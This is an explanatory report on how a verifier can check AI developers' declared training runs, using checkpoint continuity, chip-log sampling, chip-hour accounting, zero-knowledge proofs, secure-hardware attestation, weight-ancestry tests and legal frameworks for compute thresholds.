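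A merged model has several parents, so a single line of checkpoints cannot describe its history. The weight-change curve may not reveal the merge. If two models each moved a distance s from their common start, in directions at right angles, their average is 0.71s from the start and 0.71s from each parent. A verifier could mistake a change of that size for an ordinary training segment.

The verifier can check a merged model by repeating the arithmetic, as with averaged checkpoints, if the developer declares every parent model, the merging formula and any random choices, such as which weight changes it set to zero. Repeating the arithmetic takes little compute, but each parent needs its own training record, and a fault in any parent also affects the merged model.

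Even without a merge, the obvious parent may be the wrong one. Altaf found that the published OLMo 2 1B model from supervised fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main version of the pre-trained model, but 0.995 with the last checkpoint of a separately published branch. Altaf concludes that the branch was the real parent, but has not confirmed this with the developers. The difference from the main version still looked like ordinary fine-tuning on the rank measures, so a verifier should compute the cosine similarity between a model and its supposed parent before interpreting any weight change.

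### Why distillation leaves no splice

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's record does not include the teacher's weights. Training produces each student checkpoint from the previous one, so the curve has no jump between unrelated models. An accurate record therefore passes the memorization test and re-execution.

The weight changes from distillation resemble those from other supervised training. Zhu and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1, as a supervised fine-tuned model. Only 2.8% of its weights kept their bfloat16 value. Cai and colleagues found that distillation and supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by amounts of the same order of magnitude.

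A developer could therefore report every step of the student's training correctly while leaving out where the text came from. This matters if a rule limits total computation, because training the teacher may have taken far more computation than training the student. The verifier should ask which model generated each synthetic dataset and request that model's record or, if it belongs to another company, logs of the requests and answers.

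### How a verifier should treat these stages

The verifier needs a separate baseline of weight changes for each training stage. The changes in a reinforcement-learning segment would be almost invisible on a plot that included pre-training, and even an undeclared supervised stage within that segment could look small. The first segment of a stage often has a new optimizer state and a warm-up, so neighbouring segments are a poor comparison, and the verifier should always re-run that first segment.

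Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction of the weight change developed almost linearly during reinforcement learning, but not during supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Successive weight changes during reinforcement learning may therefore point in more similar directions than they do in pre-training. A verifier who treats a nearly straight path as a sign of invented checkpoints could reject a genuine training run.

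Checkpoints should be closer together than in pre-training because a few hundred steps can make up an entire stage. For a supervised stage of 2,000 steps, saving every 50 steps gives 40 segments. If one of them is false, the verifier has to re-run 38 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding it, so it may as well re-run all 40. If the stage used 1% of the pre-training computation, re-running all of it takes about as much computation as the low-compute tests on the pre-training record.

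Repeating reinforcement learning in full can take too much compute. The verifier can instead reuse the recorded answers, check a random sample of them against the weights that supposedly generated them, and re-run a larger share of the updates than in pre-training.

A developer could also fine-tune the model after the last declared checkpoint, which takes very little hardware. Shavit excludes small-scale training, including fine-tuning of existing large models, from his scheme for monitoring data-centre chips. Altaf's supervised runs each took under four hours on a single graphics processor with 6 GB of memory. The continuity check on the released model would reveal training on that scale, which monitoring large clusters would miss.

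## What checkpoints cannot show and what other evidence can

Every test so far relies on a record the developer provides. If the developer also trained a second model without disclosing it, even a fully accurate record of the first can reveal nothing about the second. To find the undisclosed run, the verifier needs evidence from the machines used for training. The verifier needs other kinds of evidence if a model comes without intermediate checkpoints or if the developer won't let the weights leave its premises.

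### Runs the developer never declared

In Shavit's scheme for monitoring data centres, each chip logs the piece of a large model's weights that it holds in memory during training. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses training, copies that piece to the developer's storage and keeps a hash of it. The timing has to be random because a developer could prepare for a fixed schedule.

Inspectors later read the hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them, and the verifier tests that record in the usual way. A hash that matches no declared run is evidence of an undeclared run. The developer must keep records of small runs too, since a piece of the weights does not show how large the run was.

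The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely one chip is to expose the run. Suppose a run needs H operations and lasts T days, on chips that each perform A operations a day. It then occupies at least H/(A·T) of the developer's C chips. If each chip logs f snapshots a day on average, a chip that worked on the run throughout has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−f·T). To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to check this many chips every T days:

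s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (A·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·T)))

Training Google's PaLM took 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 29,600 days of work for one H100 at full speed. Finishing a run of that size in 30 days would take at least 988 H100s, about 1% of the chips of a developer that owns 100,000. If each chip logged one snapshot every ten days, 95% of those 988 would have logged at least one during the run. Each inspected chip therefore has a 0.94% chance of exposing the run, and 245 inspections a month give a 90% chance of catching it. Larger runs use more chips, so catching them takes fewer inspections.

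Shavit also estimated the effort for the whole world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee covers runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation.

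Random inspection works only if the verifier knows who owns every chip. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable ones in 2023. But developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell those jobs from training. So some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

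### Comparing declared computation with chip-hours

A check that takes less work is to compare the computation the declared run needed with the computation the developer's machines could have done. Training takes about 6·N·D operations for N weights and D tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the computer calculates the gradients.

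One example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. With 405 billion weights, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the example assumes that training achieves 40% of that rate.

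```
declared computation    6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵
one chip-hour           0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 ≈ 1.44 × 10¹⁸
chip-hours needed       3.8 × 10²⁵ / 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 26.4 million
time on 16,384 chips    about 1,610 hours, or 67 days
```

If the cluster had been busy for 100 days, the developer would have to explain the other 33 days, which would have been enough for another 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, half as many as in the declared run.

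The assumed 40% can be far too high. By the same formula, Open-1B needed about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, which should take about 2,700 chip-hours, but training took about 32,000, twelve times as many. Much of the gap is legitimate, because Open-1B's reproducible arithmetic made training five to seven times slower. A verifier who assumed 40% would have suspected that more than nine tenths of the computation had gone into something else. Timing a re-executed segment on similar machines and multiplying by the number of segments gives a better estimate.

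The formula also needs adjusting for some models and training methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N counts only the weights that each token uses. For reinforcement learning, the total must include the compute used to generate answers. Failed experiments and customers' requests also use chip-hours, so more chip-hours than the formula predicts are a reason to ask questions, not proof of a hidden run. The chip-hour figure should come from someone other than the developer, such as the cloud company that rented out the machines.

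### Proving each step cryptographically

Re-execution covers only the segments that the verifier has the resources to repeat. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover every step. It lets the verifier confirm that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the private inputs, which here are the weights and data. Producing the proof takes the developer a lot of computation, but the verifier can usually check it in less than a second.

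This is still far too slow for pre-training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving the 80,957 steps of the Open-1B run would take more than two years, and Open-1B has about 160 times as many weights as the classifier.

Proofs take less computation with low-rank adapters because training changes far fewer numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31 seconds at rank 16, with 8 milliseconds to check each proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report training proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, a system called VeriLoRA proves one adapter step in about 250 seconds, so a fine-tuning run of 1,840 steps would take a little over five days to prove.

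Current proof systems prove exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while training software rounds fractions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that such a proof covers a different computation from the one the chips performed. This is a serious gap for a verifier who wants to know how a particular checkpoint was produced.

Their own proposal is to prove that random samples of the real computation are correct. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of one training step. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step. The auditor also installs a device that hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot simply invent results for work it never did. The auditor then names a step and some random entries in its results, and the developer repeats the step and proves that those entries are correct. If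 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 randomly chosen entries include none of the wrong ones is 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the training deterministic. They quote an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. But their design is only a blueprint with thirteen open problems, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. They consider a proof of gradient calculations for a model with a million weights the riskiest part, and write that nobody has demonstrated one. The figures for Kaizen contradict this, unless the claim is about proofs of the chips' own rounded arithmetic.

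### Attestation by secure hardware

Hardware can provide evidence of a computation with much less overhead, if the verifier trusts the manufacturer. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that protects programs and data even from the machine's operating system. When the enclave starts, the hardware signs a hash of the software inside, and a verifier can check that signature remotely, a process called attestation. If the training program also records hashes of its data and final weights, the signed statement links the software, data and weights.

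Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, demonstrated a version of this using a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, to bind the code and data to the resulting weights. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

Secure hardware slows training mainly because the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another. The reported overheads differ enormously:

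| Study | Set-up | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, default settings | four chips, average of several models | 8.68 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues, default settings | four chips, GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues, larger transfers | four chips, GPT-2-XL | 3.03 times as long |
| Asad and Grunseid, 16-bit | eight chips, 41 billion weights | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 16-bit | eight chips, mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 11% |
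| Asad and Grunseid, 8-bit | eight chips, 41 billion weights | 24% |

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that securing many small messages caused most of the overhead, which is why sending fewer, larger ones helped so much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used different software and split the work differently, so the table does not measure two years of progress. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures. They also tested only one machine, with eight chips, and did not measure attestation or traffic between machines. A frontier run uses thousands of machines, and on their system the secure mode blocks the direct route between a chip's memory and the network.

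Some designs keep most of the computation outside the enclave. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns privacy-preserving training, leaves the gradient calculations to ordinary GPUs. An enclave on the CPU holds the model and optimizer state and checks the GPUs' work by recomputing random parts of it. This is close to re-execution, but it happens during training.

The bigger problem is that the developer usually owns the machines. After researchers showed that a device on the memory connection could defeat such protections, Intel (2025) repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. Attestation therefore works better when the developer rents machines from a company it does not control. Shavit reaches a similar conclusion about chip logs and relies on inspectors to look for the physical damage that most such attacks would leave.

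### Tracing ancestry from the final weights

Many public models come as a single file, with no intermediate checkpoints. The verifier can still test whether two models descend from the same weights, for example with the independence tests described earlier. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published a newer test in August. It uses the residual blocks that make up modern language models, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input:

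1. For each block, multiply the outgoing weight matrix by the incoming one: M = W_out·W_in. The result is a square matrix with d rows.
2. Subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each diagonal entry: R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix.
3. Compute the cosine between the R of every block in one model and the R of every block in the other, and pair up the blocks so that the total is as high as possible.
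4. Average the cosines of the paired blocks, and compare the result with the highest score among models known to be unrelated.

For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its diagonal averages −2, and subtracting that from each diagonal entry gives R rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The subtraction is important because training gives M a strong diagonal in any model of this kind. On small GPT-2 models, it reduced the similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Reordering the hidden units does not change the score, because the reordering cancels when the two matrices are multiplied. A plain cosine between the weights lost more than 93% of its signal when Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units of four public models.

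In the test on GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, every descendant scored at least 0.855, even with up to 70% of its weights removed, and no unrelated model scored above 0.004. The scores separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but the 45 pairs came from only three original models.

Thakur and Khoury then compared Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with ten public checkpoints of the same shape:

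| Checkpoint | Relation to LLaMA-2 7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | descendant | 0.996 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | descendant | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama 7B | descendant, after extensive further training | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | independent | 0.0004 |
| Six others | independent | within 0.00005 of zero |

The paper reports that all seven independent models scored below 0.00005, but its own figure for OpenLLaMA contradicts this. The error hardly matters, since even CodeLlama scored 840 times higher than OpenLLaMA. The formal statistical evidence is weaker than that gap suggests, because with seven unrelated models for comparison, the smallest p-value the method can give is 1/8. A court might reasonably ask for more comparison models.

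Shared ancestry is a much weaker claim than a full history. The score is the same whether A is compared with B or B with A, so it cannot show whether A came from B, B came from A, or both came from a third model. It also does not show what data the models were trained on or how much training they had. As with the independence tests, a high score cannot rule out a splice between two branches of one run. Distilled students scored about 0.002 because they learn from their teacher's answers but inherit none of its weights.

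A low score does not prove independence either. Further training weakens the signal, as it did with CodeLlama, and in one small-model experiment, deliberate suppression brought the score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss of performance. The method also needs the weights of both models, and the models must have the same depth and width. It is most useful against a developer that claims to have started from random weights but started from someone else's model.

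### Checking a record without taking it away

A trusted cluster, an isolated group of machines, would let the verifier test a record without seeing the files. In Shavit's design, the developer loads the files onto the cluster. The cluster checks them against hashes the verifier already holds, runs the tests and reports whether the record passed. The verifier can also run programs there to check whether training followed the rules, such as a limit on the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning.

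The cluster needs enough computing power to repeat segments of training, and hardware similar enough to the developer's to keep the noise low. Shavit expects such clusters to be hard to maintain. They could be smaller if the developer re-ran parts of training in its own data centre and answered the verifier's questions, leaving only the confidential comparisons for the neutral machines.

If the hardware is too rare to duplicate, the verifier can work on the developer's premises. The files stay where they are, but the verifier has to trust machines that the developer controls. Attestation and comparing a few segments on a neutral cluster both help with this problem. Shavit suggests two ways to inspect chip logs: inspectors can visit the data centre, check the chips' serial numbers, read the logs and look for tampering, or the developer can remove its storage and send the servers to a neutral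 site.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of these visits. In the system that Liang and colleagues built, the developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on that text. Despite its name, the system does not prove training steps. A proof for 512 tokens should take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. These times were estimated by adding separate measurements on artificial inputs, not by timing a complete proof.

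The memorization test needs only a checkpoint's losses, so it could work this way. Comparing 100 declared texts with 100 random training texts at two checkpoints requires 400 losses, which would take about five and a half hours to prove at 50 seconds each. The weights would stay secret, but the auditor would see the 200 texts. Liang and colleagues suggest using the loss on a single text as a sign of memorization, but they have not tried it on a training record.

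### Laws, treaties and the developer's cooperation

The rules closest to this kind of checking set thresholds for training computation. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses about 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A United States executive order used 10²⁶ until another order revoked it in January 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both relied on developers' own reports. Aguirre and Millet make the same criticism of the training documentation that the AI Act requires.

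A threshold alone does not give a verifier the files needed to check it. In the Llama example, the 33 unexplained days would have been enough to train a second model well above the European threshold, and only outside evidence about the chips would have revealed it. Before a regulator can use checkpoints, the law has to specify which files the developer must keep and for how long, when the developer must publish their hashes, and who may run computations on them.

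The case for settling verification early comes mostly from arms control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that states need a working method of verification before they negotiate, because agreements without one carry little weight. Nuclear safeguards include material accounting, inspections and environmental samples, while the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any verification system. Shavit adds that companies already keep financial records for regulators, and suggests that responsible developers voluntarily start publishing hashes of their training records. This would show that the procedure works, though it would not rule out undisclosed models.

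The most obvious objection is that verification takes storage, time and money. At 14 bytes per weight, one full checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes 5.7 TB, and a thousand take 5.7 PB. The developer also loses time whenever training pauses for a snapshot, and somebody has to pay for re-execution. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and warns that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply. A modest system may therefore catch more than a thorough one if developers are more willing to join it.

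The risk to secrecy is harder to estimate. A trusted cluster protects the files only as long as both sides are right to trust it, and a leak of the weights cannot be undone. Rival states would also have to agree on hardware that one of them, or a company based in one of them, probably designed.

All of these methods need some cooperation. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and a national regulator can add fines or criminal penalties. Between states, even an agreed right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a challenge inspection, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no member ever has.
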